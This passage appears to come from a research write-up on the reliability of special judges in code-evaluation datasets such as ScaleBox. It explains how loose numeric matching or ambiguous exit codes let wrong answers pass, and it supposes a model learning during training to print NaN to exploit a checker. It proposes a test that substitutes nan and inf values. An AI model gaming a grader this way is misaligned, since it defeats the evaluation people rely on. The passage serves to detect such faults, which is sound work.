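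Zheng and colleagues also estimated how often tolerances matter. In a dataset of 34,757 problems, a language model judged that 14.57% need a special judge, and that 21.74% of those, or about 1,100 problems, need one because of a tolerance. If the 27 test problems had the same mix, about six involved a tolerance, but there are no separate results for them.

ScaleBox first tries a quick match that allows for small numeric differences, and runs its judge only if the match fails. If the quick match is too loose, a wrong answer passes without reaching the judge. The judges also signal rejection with exit code 1, which Python returns when a script crashes, so the exit code doesn't distinguish a crashed judge from a wrong answer.

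Overall percentages like these depend on which mistakes are common in the submissions. Few submissions print NaN, so a checker that accepts NaN for every problem could still score 100% on both measures. If a model then learns to print NaN during training, the fault could affect most of its submissions even though it affected none in the study.

The existing data from any of these studies could be used to measure the fault directly. For each accepted numeric output, a script can replace one number at a time with each of "nan", "-nan", "inf" and "1e999", and count how often the checker still accepts the output. An output with three numbers gives twelve tests, and the checker should reject all twelve if the correct answers are finite.
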